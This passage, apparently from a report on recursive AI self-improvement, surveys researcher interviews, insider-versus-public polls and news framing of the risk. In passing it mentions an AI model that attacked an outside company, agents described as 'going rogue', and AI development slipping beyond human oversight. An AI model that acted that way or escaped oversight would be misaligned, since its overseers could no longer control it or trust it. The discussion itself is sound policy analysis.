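Lakshya Jain and Kobe Yank-Jacobs, who discussed the early-summer poll for The Argument, think the danger from AI will remain theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives. Opinion could then change quickly, but Yank-Jacobs worries that it would take a crisis. Voters in that poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in manufacturing or software engineering, the two most exposed to AI. Software engineering is also the part of AI research that companies have automated most, so a ban on automating it would restrict RSI even if voters only wanted to protect programmers' jobs.

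## How the views of AI insiders and outsiders differ

Most people who answer polls about superintelligence have never seen a frontier AI company at work. Pollsters can rarely reach insiders, the people who work or recently worked at such a company. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed some insiders for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, along with academics, who know the technology well but do not build the most capable models.

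### Twenty-five interviews about automating AI research

Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers to interviews, and the 25 who agreed spoke with them in August or September 2025. The team found seven of them by searching for papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement (RSI) and eight through workshops at two large machine learning conferences. It found the other ten through personal contacts and by asking interviewees to suggest people who might disagree with them. Seven of the 25 worked at a frontier company and four had left one. Nine were academics, including five PhD students, and the remaining five worked at other technology companies or nonprofits.

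Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes. The team removed names and employers from the transcripts, so company researchers could criticise their employers or call the danger exaggerated with little risk to their careers. Field alone identified the recurring themes. The team used Anthropic's model Claude to classify each person's position on the main questions, one transcript at a time, with "unsure" as an option. Nobody measured whether a second reader would have coded the themes the same way, so the exact counts are less reliable than the broad patterns.

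The interviews were about AI systems that contribute meaningfully to developing frontier models. This automation of AI research is much broader than RSI without human involvement, and today's coding agents would arguably qualify. Of the 25 interviewees, 20 named automating AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Their usual reason, which 18 interviewees gave in some form, was that it would make every other danger arrive sooner. Seventeen feared that AI would develop faster than people could understand or control it, and six worried that whoever automated research first would gain a lead that nobody could close.

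Sixteen of the 25 also doubted, at some point in the interview, that progress would become explosive. At least 11 people must therefore have both named automated research as a top risk and expressed this doubt. Someone can be unsure that progress will become explosive and still rank automated research among the worst dangers because of what would happen if it did.

The figure of 20 out of 25 is weak evidence about AI researchers in general. Most of the interviewees had published on self-improving AI or a related subject, and the team found some through contacts it had made in a training programme for AI safety researchers. The programme also funded the study. Field and colleagues do not claim to have found a consensus. Their interviews are much better evidence of why researchers hold certain views than of how many hold them.

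### Models that the public may never see

According to the paper's abstract, 17 of the 25 expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve AI with advanced coding or research abilities for internal use. But in the body of the paper, only ten of the 20 people who answered clearly expected companies to keep such models to themselves, while four expected public release and six gave mixed answers. One possibility was that companies would sell a weaker version and keep the best one. The 17 probably include most of the people who gave mixed answers.

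The main reason to keep a model internal, raised in 12 interviews, is that selling it would help competitors with their own research. Another is that computing power is scarce. A former company researcher thought $100,000 of it might do research that would cost $1 million in salaries, in which case a company would lose money by renting it to customers for less. In favor of selling, a startup founder argued that companies need to raise another $20 billion every year and can only do so by showing investors growing revenue.

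Events since then fit the mixed answers best. Field (2026), in *What to Do When AI Builds Its Own Successor*, points out that the OpenAI model that attacked an outside company in July was not available to the public, and that the US government temporarily suspended access to Anthropic's Claude Mythos. But OpenAI and Anthropic both launched new models in September, while OpenAI held back a more powerful one, according to The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. If this continues, the public and most academics will keep judging the danger of self-improving AI from models weaker than the ones that do the research.

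### Why company researchers and academics disagree about the path

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated AI research, with models improving step by step as they have so far. Academics were more divided, and several saw major obstacles. Field reports that 12 of the 21 people who addressed the question clearly expected existing trends to continue until AI could do the work of human AI researchers.

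One company scientist argued that a model very good at coding is already almost good enough for machine learning research. A PhD student, by contrast, argued that the best research ideas are rare exceptions, which even people with decades of experience struggle to recognise in advance, and that models tend to learn what is typical. Both sides accepted part of the other's case. Fifteen interviewees distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and many of them expected having ideas to be harder to automate. They disagreed about whether models need a breakthrough to produce good ideas or just more of the same progress.

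The interviewees' opinions did not always match their type of employer. A professor said he could see no obstacle to automating the work of a PhD student, while a company scientist objected to the "all or nothing view" of self-improvement and expected it to be gradual. Only two of the 25 clearly dismissed the idea that AI could improve itself recursively, but they make Field's later statement that the interviewees "do not disagree about whether recursive AI improvement is possible" slightly too strong.

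The interviewers also asked what would change people's minds. According to Field, some of the milestones that people suggested have since been reached. Models have matched the best humans at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and the researcher Andrej Karpathy has built a system in which an agent changes some code, trains a model, decides whether to keep the change and starts again. Some sceptics had asked for more, such as an AI that proposes a new way of training models and shows that it works on a large one. Field does not report going back to the sceptics to ask whether they had changed their minds.

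### Red lines and transparency

Red lines, such as the one in the Beijing statement, are limits that should trigger a strong response if anyone crosses them. The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines are a good idea, and even supporters saw three difficulties with them.

Thresholds are hard to specify. A company or inspector can easily check a model's score on a coding test, but the score doesn't reliably show whether the model is dangerous. "Autonomous self-improvement" is much closer to what people fear, but nobody knows how to measure it. A forecasting researcher thought this trade-off was unavoidable, because the more concrete a threshold is, the less it has to do with the risk of an intelligence explosion.

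Compliance is also hard to verify. A company researcher said it would be "a nightmare" to get people to prove they were obeying the rules. Others thought enforcement would require authoritarian control or more surveillance than anyone could justify.

The third difficulty is timing a red line late enough to allow useful work but early enough to be of use. Another company researcher predicted that AI might reach any threshold chosen now and that this would turn out to be "not that big of a deal". Events over the following year partly supported this view. If governments had drawn a red line in 2025 at AI writing most of a company's code, Anthropic would have crossed it by May 2026, and the crossing did not by itself cause a disaster. But nobody could have been sure of that in 2025, and red lines are meant for decisions that have to be made under such uncertainty.

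A former company researcher called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Their main fault is that they don't distinguish harmless cases from dangerous ones, but persuasion doesn't affect them either. This would be an advantage if, as Conitzer fears, AI systems become good at persuading people that the next step is safe.

Five interviewees clearly preferred transparency to fixed thresholds, often without being asked about it. The proposals included compulsory reports on how far companies have automated their research, more information for outsiders about the models companies use internally, and meaningful human oversight. Transparency appeals to people who are unsure where AI is heading, because they can support finding out more without deciding now what would be too dangerous. It also addresses the worry that the fastest progress will happen out of sight.

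Later summaries suggest broader support for transparency than the figure of five people out of 25. According to the abstract, almost all participants favoured it, and Field writes that they "universally agreed" on the need for the public and the government to know more. The figure and both summaries can all be true if nearly everyone wanted more reporting but few had considered it as a replacement for red lines, and they do not show that researchers reject limits.

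Transparency can't replace limits entirely. A report to the government doesn't stop a company, so somebody has to decide what in a report would justify stepping in, which amounts to setting a red line. Field mainly recommends gathering information. He wants Congress to question company leaders and senior researchers under oath, and a government centre to track AI's abilities and regularly interview company researchers in confidence. He would also fund research into verifying treaties, which the company researcher called a nightmare.

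### How far insiders are from the public

In three surveys, the American public and people who know AI better answered the same questions, but only one survey focused on insiders. In *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic compared its own staff with US adults. The polling firm Morning Consult surveyed 10,980 adults from 11 to 23 August, and Anthropic surveyed 1,334 employees from 9 to 12 August, according to NDTV's *AI Insiders Far More Bullish Than Public On Nobel-Level Discovery*.

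Pew Research Center's *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (2025) is based on surveys from August to October 2024 of 5,410 randomly recruited adults and 1,013 experts living in the United States who had written or presented papers at AI conferences. The newest panel comparison is Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), from April and May 2026. Its panel also includes superforecasters, who have an unusually good record of predicting events of all kinds.

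| What people said | US public | People closer to AI, or better at forecasting |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 (Sacher and colleagues) | 39% | Anthropic staff: 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of their current job by 2030 (Sacher and colleagues) | 5% of workers | Anthropic staff: over half |
| AI will benefit them personally (Pew Research Center) | 24% | Experts: 76% |
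| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years (Pew Research Center) | 17% | Experts: 56% |
| AI will be good for the US over the next 20 years (Forecasting Research Institute) | 42% | Experts: 58%. Superforecasters: 70% |
| Too little regulation is a bigger worry than too much (Pew Research Center) | About 60% | Experts: 56% |

None of these questions is about whether the risk of self-improving AI is worth taking. The closest is the Anthropic survey's question about how much of the work of building a frontier model AI does. The median employee thought AI was already doing 51% of it and would do 80% by the end of 2027 and 95% in 2030, according to TecnoAndroid's *Anthropic, il 91% dello staff vede un’IA da Nobel entro il 2030*. The 51% figure is almost twice Anthropic's own August estimate of 26%, which covered only work that AI did with broad supervision. Even at 95%, people would still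 do some of the work, so most staff were not necessarily predicting that AI would build its successor alone.

The measurement of the 52-point gap on Nobel-level discoveries has some weaknesses. Park (2026), in *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구*, explains that the public respondents came from an online panel that anyone can join. Anthropic weighted the public's answers to match the population but did not weight its staff's answers. Only the public could answer "don't know". Between 12% and 21% did so, depending on the question, and Sacher and colleagues left them out. Including them would lower the public's 39% to between 31% and 34%, so the published gap is, if anything, too small.

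Public opinion may also be changing. When Morning Consult asked 7,613 adults the question again from 17 to 24 September, 44% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030. Amodei had called for a slowdown less than a week before the survey began, which may have persuaded some people that AI was more powerful than they had thought.

Staff and the public seem to have similar ideas of what powerful AI would do to the job market but very different ideas of when it will arrive. In both groups, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment. About a quarter of each group thought that today's AI could design, carry out and publish a scientific study as well as a qualified professional, TecnoAndroid reports. But about nine in ten staff expected AI to be able to do so by 2027, compared with 38% of the public.

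Pew's survey is better evidence about the AI profession as a whole than about insiders, meaning people who work at frontier companies. Most of its experts probably did not work at such companies, because Pew chose them for speaking or publishing at 21 conferences on subjects that included ethics and social science. The findings are still often taken as a comparison of insiders and outsiders. For example, a summary of Robert Wiblin's interview with Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society, describes a "night and day" gap between the public and "AI insiders".

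The size of the gap also depends on who represents the public. Pew and the Forecasting Research Institute both asked about AI's effect on the country over the same period. Nearly the same share of experts expected a good effect in both surveys, but the public's share was 25 points higher in the institute's. Gallup found Americans more negative about AI in 2026 than in 2025, so optimism is unlikely to have risen that much since 2024. A likelier reason is that Pew's respondents answer surveys on all kinds of subjects, whereas the institute's have agreed to make repeated forecasts about AI. The answer options may also have differed.

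Outside experts tend to expect slower progress than insiders do. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that the vast majority of the panel's forecasts fell far short of company leaders' claims about imminent superintelligence. In 2026 the median expert expected artificial general intelligence (AGI) to arrive in 2050, assuming that it arrives this century. This forecast used a demanding definition of AGI, which had to outperform 90% of professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost.

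That date is a forecast of when more than half of the panel would agree that AGI had arrived, so respondents were predicting their colleagues' judgement as well as the technology. Comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* show that the institute had to correct its first report after readers found an error connected with this kind of question. Murphy and colleagues also found that experts disagreed widely, with some expecting AGI much sooner than the median date.

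### Whether experience explains the gap

Insiders usually explain their expectations by pointing to what they have seen. One former company researcher told Field and colleagues that people inside remember what models could do two and four years ago, as well as all the arguments that progress would stop, which "just turned out to be false". Anthropic's staff have larger budgets for AI tools and often try models before the public can, according to IT之家's *Anthropic 内部调查*. Peter McCrory, Anthropic's chief economist, says the company is about a year and a half ahead of the wider economy in using AI.

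TecnoAndroid reasonably objects that if better access explained the gap, insiders should also be more impressed by current AI. Yet the two groups judged its performance on complex tasks similarly. An insider could answer that the gap comes from having watched AI improve, and that someone who first tried a chatbot last year has not seen much of that improvement.

People who use AI more expect more from it. Among Americans who have never used it at work, 28% thought that by 2030 it would be able to do at least seven of the eight tasks in the survey, which ranged from routine emails to a Nobel-level discovery. The share was 56% among regular users at work and 96% among Anthropic staff. Experience could explain some of the gap between Anthropic staff and the public, but people who expect a lot from AI are also more likely to start using it. A technical job makes less difference. Regular users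 in computing, engineering and science expected AI to be able to do 40% of their work by 2030, while Anthropic staff expected 75%.

Another way to test the insiders' claim is to compare how well insiders and outsiders have predicted progress. In spring 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and the public to predict the longest software task that any AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The experts' median was 3.4 hours and the public's was 3. METR's tests showed a model reaching 3.1 hours on 8 May, before the survey closed. Murphy and colleagues had reported that the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize problem by 2040. OpenAI's agents solved one within a year. That result is consistent with the forecast, but both cases suggest that insiders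 have been closer to the truth about the speed of progress. They do not show that insiders are right about whether people can control the result.

The evidence is mixed on whether experience with AI makes people less worried about it. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) reports that the Claude users whose work had sped up most were more concerned about losing jobs to AI. In Gallup's 37-country survey, however, frequent users tended to be more optimistic, according to The Insider's *Опрос Gallup показал, что ИИ боятся только на Западе*. The United States, home to most of the leading AI companies, was still one of the three countries with more negative than positive feelings. Gallup's Pablo Diego-Rosell said that researchers cannot yet explain why Western countries are so anxious.

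### Selection, money and academic culture

Companies also attract people who already believe in the technology. For each task in the survey, at most 2% of Anthropic's staff thought AI would never be capable of it, compared with 19% to 40% of the public. Someone who thinks AI will never do much has little reason to apply for a job there. Several of Field and colleagues' interviewees said that "deep believers" tend to leave universities for the companies.

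An interest in AI strong enough to bring someone to Anthropic's website seems to go with high expectations of economic growth, even among people who don't work at the company. In September, 23,075 volunteers filled in a shorter version of Anthropic's questionnaire on the site. Anthropic used an economic model to work out the growth each person's answers implied. The median American adult's answers implied that the US economy would grow by 5.4% in 2030, the website visitors' 12.5%, and the staff's 17.1%. The visitors' answers were closer to the staff's than to the public's, although most visitors cannot have worked for Anthropic, which has far fewer than 23,075 employees. Some may have worked at other AI companies, though, and the visitors came from 146 countries, while the public sample was American.

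To tell whether insiders' views come from who chooses to join AI companies or from what they experience there, researchers would have to survey the same people before they joined and again a few years later. The closest substitute is the four former company researchers in the interviews, but their views on the path to automated research were mixed, and four people are too few to support a conclusion.

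The effect of financial interest is harder to test because it can push insiders in opposite directions. A company gains if investors believe its models will soon be very powerful, but loses if governments believe they are too dangerous to build. TecnoAndroid notes that the value of a company like Anthropic depends heavily on expectations of what AI will do. The 91% therefore measures a strong conviction shared by people who benefit from it, and does not show that their forecast is accurate.

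Two findings suggest that money is not the whole explanation. Company researchers described the same expectations to Field and colleagues in confidence, when they had no investors to impress. Superforecasters, whose reputation depends on accuracy, were also closer to the AI experts than to the public on the arrival of AGI and the effect on the country. Neither finding rules out that people's salaries and shares influence what they sincerely believe.

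Pew found that 60% of experts at universities had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. The two groups had similar confidence in the government, so company experts are not simply more trusting in general. They may know more about how carefully companies work, or self-interest may make them reluctant to think badly of their employers.

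Fear of losing work or money can also keep people quiet. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports on a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82% of AI workers said they had at some point stayed silent in a meeting about a concern over safety, capability or accuracy because speaking seemed risky for their career. As reasons, 42% cited fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40% fear of losing company shares. The survey shows that silence in a meeting is poor evidence of agreement. However, the 82% does not measure suppressed fear of AI systems improving themselves, because "AI workers" is a much wider group than frontier company staff and the question covered ordinary accuracy problems as well as safety.

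Academics also face pressure to be sceptical. One professor told Field and colleagues that scepticism is part of university culture, where someone who doesn't criticise an idea seems not to know enough. A PhD student said that people who raise an intelligence explosion risk "being derided for being a bit of a crackpot", and a company researcher thought that academics feared losing funding. But interviewees at the companies said their leaders encouraged such discussions. Because researchers are rewarded for different views in universities and companies, they could move towards their colleagues' opinion without learning anything new about AI.

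These norms may affect what academics say more than what they believe. In the large surveys, few researchers named extinction as their biggest worry, but when asked directly, many said there was a real chance of it. The subject is also becoming more respectable, and a leading machine learning conference held a workshop on recursive self-improvement in 2026.

The divide may also be partly between Silicon Valley and everywhere else, though the evidence for this is the impressions of a handful of people. A professor from China told Field and colleagues that people there mostly consider an intelligence explosion impossible or many years away, and that Chinese companies focus mainly on applications that make money. Some European interviewees described similar doubts.

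### Who would gain and who would lose

Experience and selection help explain why insiders expect faster progress, but what people stand to gain or lose is more useful for explaining why they would want it to continue.

Anthropic staff expect other people to lose jobs in the short run while their own employer hires. Most of them thought US unemployment, now 4.2%, would exceed 12% in 2030, according to IT之家, while most American workers expected it to be around 8% or lower. But 95% of the staff also expected Anthropic to employ more people within a year, NDTV reports. The staff's unemployment and hiring forecasts cover different periods, and many staff expect AI to take over most of their present tasks by 2030.

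The gains could be just as uneven. Open Magazine's *AI Could Boost US Economy but Squeeze Jobs and Wages, Anthropic Warns* describes three economic scenarios from Anthropic. AI raises output in all of them, but faster automation could leave office workers with flat wages or no jobs, and a larger share of income would go to the owners of capital. Employees who hold shares in an AI company would receive some of that capital income, while most people have only their wages.

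Other benefits would reach nearly everyone. In Anthropic's Public Record survey of 51,993 Americans in late 2025, 48% chose curing serious diseases as one of their three biggest hopes for AI, while 64% worried about jobs, according to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs and their independent thinking to AI*. A cure would help outsiders as much as insiders if both could afford it, so unequal stakes explain disagreements about work and money better than they explain disagreements about medicine or extinction, where everyone would share the result.

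### Worried insiders and sceptical outsiders

AI insiders and outsiders are each divided on whether to accept the risk of self-improving AI. In September 2026 the nonprofit Palisade Research published video interviews with 12 current and former staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Neel Nanda, who still works at DeepMind, put the chance of human extinction from AI at 10% or more and called this "ridiculously high".

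According to SMARTmania, Nanda says he would leave if he did not believe that his work directly reduces the danger. If he is right, a high estimate of the risk is a reason to stay. Lowering the chance of extinction by just a thousandth of a percentage point would save, on average, 80,000 of the 8 billion people alive today. By the same calculation, someone whose research slightly speeds up a dangerous race could do as much harm. Safety research that makes a powerful model easier to sell can both reduce the danger and speed up the race.

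Nanda's colleague Mary Phuong advised viewers to be suspicious of her because a lab pays her salary. Jeffrey Ladish had similar worries but left Anthropic because he thinks AI development needs real government oversight. Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind, puts the chance of extinction at about 50%. He told Reuters that companies exaggerate how much competition prevents them from slowing down.

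These 12 people are not typical of company staff. Palisade acknowledges that it approached people through its own contacts, that those with something to say were more likely to agree to take part, and that safety teams are over-represented. But even a few such cases show that people can work at a frontier company without thinking the risk is acceptable. Some insiders may consider the risk far too high for humanity and still think their own presence reduces it.

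Some people also oppose limits because they doubt the danger. Yann LeCun, a longtime professor and former Meta scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), he considers "capture and centralized control of AI" the biggest danger, because AI will filter nearly everything people read and hear. On that view, strict rules that only the largest companies can afford would make the main problem worse. In the interviews, too, the people with little concern about automated research were mostly academics. Such people would let RSI research continue without regarding it as a gamble.

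Dividing people into "insiders" and "outsiders" combines two questions that Field separates: whether AI can surpass humans through recursive self-improvement (RSI), and whether that would be good or bad. He found that people's answers to the first did not determine their answers to the second. An optimist who expects RSI may want it soon to advance science and medicine, believing that people could still set the goals. A pessimist who expects it may want a ban, or may take a job at a frontier company to make it safer. Someone who doubts that RSI will happen could oppose a pause as pointless, or support one over concerns about jobs, misinformation or the power of a few companies.

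## How news coverage presents the choice

Most people outside the AI companies will never read a paper on the intelligence explosion. They learn most of what they know about recursive self-improvement (RSI) from journalists, who have to fit a technical argument with an uncertain conclusion into a headline and a few hundred words. In doing so, journalists choose a frame, a way of presenting the issue that makes some considerations more prominent than others. The frame may affect whether readers think of RSI as a risk that somebody could refuse or as a disaster already on its way.

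### One interview, three headlines

In December 2025 the Guardian published an interview with Jared Kaplan, the chief scientist and a co-owner of Anthropic, titled *'Ultimate risk': AI pioneer warns of danger of humans losing control* (Booth, 2025). Kaplan believes humanity will have to decide by 2030 whether to let AI systems train themselves to become more powerful. He thinks the decision could come as early as 2027, and that it might trigger a beneficial intelligence explosion or be the moment when humans lose control. He said that efforts to align AI with human interests had succeeded so far, but that letting AI improve itself recursively was "in some ways the ultimate risk". He urged governments and society to take part in what he called "the biggest decision".

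Futurism, a technology news site, soon covered the interview in Landymore's *Anthropic’s Chief Scientist Says We’re Rapidly Approaching the Moment That Could Doom Us All*. Landymore quotes Kaplan explaining the danger that, once no person is involved in the process, people may not know what the AI systems are doing or be able to control them. Kaplan also conceded that progress might stall and that today's AI might be the best there ever is, though he did not expect this.

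Kaplan gave dates for when the decision might come, but neither account reports that he gave a probability for either outcome.

The Guardian ran the interview online under the headline "'The biggest decision yet': Jared Kaplan on allowing AI to train itself" and in print under a headline about humans losing control.

| What Kaplan said | Guardian headline, online | Guardian headline, print | Futurism headline | Futurism article |
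|---|---|---|---|---|
| People have a decision to make | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| When it will come | No | No | "Rapidly approaching" | 2027 to 2030 |
| It could bring great benefits | No | No | No | Yes |
| It could go wrong | No | Humans losing control | "Doom us all" | AI growing beyond human control |
| Governments should take part | No | No | No | No |

The Guardian's editors mentioned the choice in their online headline but left out that Kaplan thought it dangerous. Their print headline included the danger, but not the fact that people could still avoid it. Futurism's editors went further by turning a loss of control into doom, which is only one of its possible results, and by presenting the moment of decision as the moment of disaster. Under the headline they added "Brace for impact", which suggests that readers can't affect the outcome.

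Landymore's article is much more balanced than its frightening headline. It includes the dates, the possible medical and scientific advances, and Kaplan's concession that progress might stall, but omits his appeal to governments and his worry that people might misuse such systems to seize power. Landymore also warns that predictions of doom are a kind of advertising for AI and mentions experts, such as Yann LeCun, who doubt that language models can become so powerful, so readers who finish the article might suspect hype.

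Three headlines on one interview illustrate how much an editor can change, but they don't measure how often editors do it.

### Five frames in the coverage of 2026

Researchers had sorted AI news into types before RSI became a common subject. *Method, Mind, and Morality* (2026) cites an analysis that proposed four narratives: existential risk, immediate risks to society, a balance of risks, and "effective accelerationism", which favours developing technology as fast as possible. Stories about RSI in 2026 have at least five frames. An example of each shows that the frame exists, but not how common it is.

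Kaplan himself framed the choice as a decision for humanity. The Hindustan Times article *Will artificial intelligence soon escape human control?* (June 2026) similarly reports that Anthropic wanted "the world" to have the option of slowing or pausing frontier development. The article is more detailed than most and explains why some research jobs will be harder to automate than others. For instance, an AI may soon write all of a company's code, but it may be much longer before one can negotiate for a collection of undigitised scientific papers.

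This frame is flawed because humanity has no way to decide collectively. In practice, companies have decided. Fortune (2026) reports that in February Anthropic dropped the central promise of its safety policy, which was not to train any model until it was sure its safeguards were good enough. Kaplan explained the change to Time less than three months after calling self-improvement a choice for everyone. The promise covered frontier training in general, not just self-improvement, but it was the closest thing Anthropic had to a rule about when to stop.

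In the second frame, AI development is a race with China. This frame appears mostly in quotations from politicians, such as President Trump's remark in September that the United States was far ahead, but writers also use it in their own voice. On 23 July, Pew Research Center (2026) introduced a survey of 3,488 American adults by mentioning concerns about the winners and losers of "a global AI race". In that survey, 22% said it was not too important or not at all important for the United States to lead the world in AI.

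Describing AI development as a race between the US and China assumes that both are pursuing the same goal. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) finds that China's public statements and actions don't clearly suggest it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the race story rests on misconceptions about China's priorities and has crowded out useful policy and international cooperation. It quotes Samm Sacks of the think tank New America, who says it is an open secret in Washington that attaching the word China to anything gets it done. This doesn't prove that China would hold back from RSI if it could build it. But coverage of who is winning leaves little room for discussing an agreement to slow down on both sides, the option that matters most to people who fear RSI.

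The third frame is doom, which can introduce even a calm discussion. *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?*, an October 2026 interview in the Harvard Gazette, opens with a "death knell for humanity" and a future in which machines treat humans as an obstacle and remove them. The interviewee, Jonathan Zittrain, a professor of law and computer science at Harvard, is far more measured. He thinks that anyone with a firm timetable for RSI is "deluded or selling something". He also raises a difficulty that the introduction omits. Someone has to define a "better" AI, and people might ask each new system to refine the definition. After a few generations the systems could be very different from the first, which makes the process hard to start and hard to predict. The doom frame leaves out both the chance that RSI will fail and anything people might do to make it safer.

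The fourth frame treats the warnings as company hype. *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, April 2026) compares AI executives with the tobacco industry. Kayser-Bril writes that cigarette companies asked for more research on harms that scientists had already found, whereas AI companies talk about future catastrophes so that politicians pay less attention to present problems such as discrimination and deepfakes. His article is about extinction risk in general, but others have applied the same frame to self-improvement. *RSI Is the New AGI*, from June, quotes Ethan Mollick, a professor at Wharton, who found "some marketing, and a lot of very sincere beliefs" in Anthropic's account of its progress. Mollick's assessment is more useful than dismissing the warnings as hype alone, because a company's possible motive for issuing a warning doesn't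 show whether the warning is correct.

Finally, some stories are about insiders asking for restraint. In September, City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reported that Jacob Coxon had left Anthropic. Coxon said the company understood the stakes but was "locked in a race to get there first", because it believed no one else would act responsibly. The article notes that Kaplan and Amodei had both backed the July letter from AI company staff. Such stories give readers good reason to take the danger seriously. They can also make company leaders, who decide what their companies train next, look as powerless as their junior staff.

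Kaplan appears in four of these stories. One presents him as the scientist who put a choice before humanity, Futurism as a prophet of doom, Fortune as an executive abandoning a pledge, and City AM as a signatory asking for limits. All four descriptions are accurate, but a reader who saw only one would have a poor idea of his position.

The frames tend to offer few options between "stop" and "go". Jackson addresses this gap in *Drawing the Line on Recursive Self-Improvement*, written for the Institute for Security and Technology, an American think tank. She asks how to tell routine AI development from true RSI, and which arrangements call for stronger safeguards. A company might, for example, let agents run experiments but not choose the tests used to decide whether a new model is safe. Much of the practical disagreement is about distinctions like this, which are hard to fit into a headline.

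### The objection to the word "self"

However they frame the choice, these stories describe AI systems that improve themselves. In November, Salvaggio (2026) asked in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* what the "self" in "self-improvement" is supposed to be. Shortly before, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had predicted that AI would match the best human AI researchers within a couple of months.

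Salvaggio starts with how models have recently become better at code and mathematics. Developers give a model problems whose answers a program can check, then train it to produce more of the kind of text that led to correct answers. This explains real gains, but it doesn't show that the model is improving at everything it would need to build a better successor. Something has to supply the signal for what counts as better and change it when it stops being useful. Salvaggio thinks a model cannot yet do this equally well at every level of its own design, so the improvement is limited to a particular loop in which somebody has replaced a human judgement with an automatic check.

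He also doubts that such a loop would keep going if people left it alone. A company's agents are copies of the same trained model, so they tend to settle on the same ideas. He compares this to the howl a microphone produces when it picks up its own loudspeaker.

His best evidence is an experiment in which researchers gave AI agents the questions behind unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading AI conference. The agents had to design and run their own studies, and the papers' authors graded the results. The agents could build the software they needed but did badly at the rest. They made poor use of feedback and persisted with approaches that had plainly failed.

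One answer is that the automation of AI research can be measured whatever people call it, without assuming that a machine has a self. Outsiders can ask how much code AI writes, how many research tasks it completes without help and how fast new models improve. *Iron Makes Iron*, an essay by an OpenAI employee writing in a personal capacity, cites METR's finding that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled in speed. It also quotes a stock market filing in which Anthropic said it might "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI.

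The essay separates weak recursion, in which a technology is a key input into its own production, from strong recursion, in which AI controls the development of its successors with little or no practical human oversight. Its author wants laws against strong recursion but fears that alarm about recursive self-improvement will lead to bad policy on weak recursion, which has long been normal in AI research.

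Measurement doesn't settle the argument, however. METR's figure covers tasks with clear answers, the kind Salvaggio expects AI to be good at. People can also measure the same loop and disagree about its strength. Naam calculates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* that the loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. But most of the estimates that Chan and colleagues use imply that the loop could already sustain itself once AI did all the research. Naam accepts that better data could prove him wrong.

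Salvaggio's objection is strongest as a point about responsibility. The phrase "AI improves itself" leaves out the people who choose the goals, buy the chips and decide which checks to automate. *Method, Mind, and Morality* summarises a related argument by Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio that debates about AI risk can confuse the autonomy of machines with that of the humans whose decisions cause the harm. Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue,” But Recent Developments Lead Increasingly-Concerned Researchers*, makes the same complaint about the word "rogue", which he thinks is great for clickbait but obscures important issues, though the incidents themselves still worried him. A loss of control would be just as serious if the system had no self, and the danger Kaplan described grows as people become less involved in the process, whatever kind of system remains in it.

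### What content analyses have measured

No content analysis of news about recursive self-improvement (RSI) appears to exist. The two most relevant studies cover AI in general and stop in autumn 2024, before newspapers regularly covered RSI.

In *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (2025), Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos collected English-language articles published between January 2022 and October 2024 in the United States, the United Kingdom, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. They used OpenAI's GPT-4o to find 36,793 descriptions of harm in 12,385 articles and sort them into seven categories. Checks against human labels gave good results.

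In the American articles, social, economic and environmental harms came first, at 37.3%, followed by malicious use at 31.1%. AI safety failures reached 20.0%, but that category includes ordinary malfunctions and limitations as well as loss of control, so the share about loss of control was smaller. On this evidence, extinction did not dominate news about AI's risks in those years.

The meaning of "safety" varied with an outlet's politics. Left-leaning American outlets wrote about unreliable systems and flimsy safeguards, while right-leaning ones wrote about AI that might escape control or annihilate humanity. Allaham and colleagues give examples of this contrast but did not count them. They could retrieve only 17.5% of the articles they had identified, and many of the rest were behind paywalls, so readers of the large subscription newspapers may have seen a different mix.

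In *The Many Morals of AI*, Piper and Pearman (2026) had two AI models write a one-sentence moral for each news article and pick keywords from it. They compared 8,924 articles about AI, from 12 English-language news organisations in North America, China, India and the Middle East, with 4,000 articles on other subjects. The morals of North American articles stressed risk, scepticism, greed and exploitation more than those of articles from the other regions, and progress, prosperity and cooperation less.

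A North American article about AI had a 33% chance of being negative in tone, compared with 13% to 15% in the other regions. Most of this gap probably doesn't come from a special fear of AI, because North American journalists were more negative than their colleagues abroad about nearly everything. Their articles on other subjects were even more likely to be negative, at 41%.

Piper and Pearman also found that the gap in cautionary morals between North America and the other regions shrank from 15.1 percentage points to 5.0 after they adjusted for tone. The adjustment may remove too much, since a story can be negative because it warns about AI. The comparison with other news is better evidence, and it suggests that American readers should discount some of the alarm in AI coverage as the usual style of American news. It can't show how much alarm the facts would justify.

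### Whether coverage changes opinions

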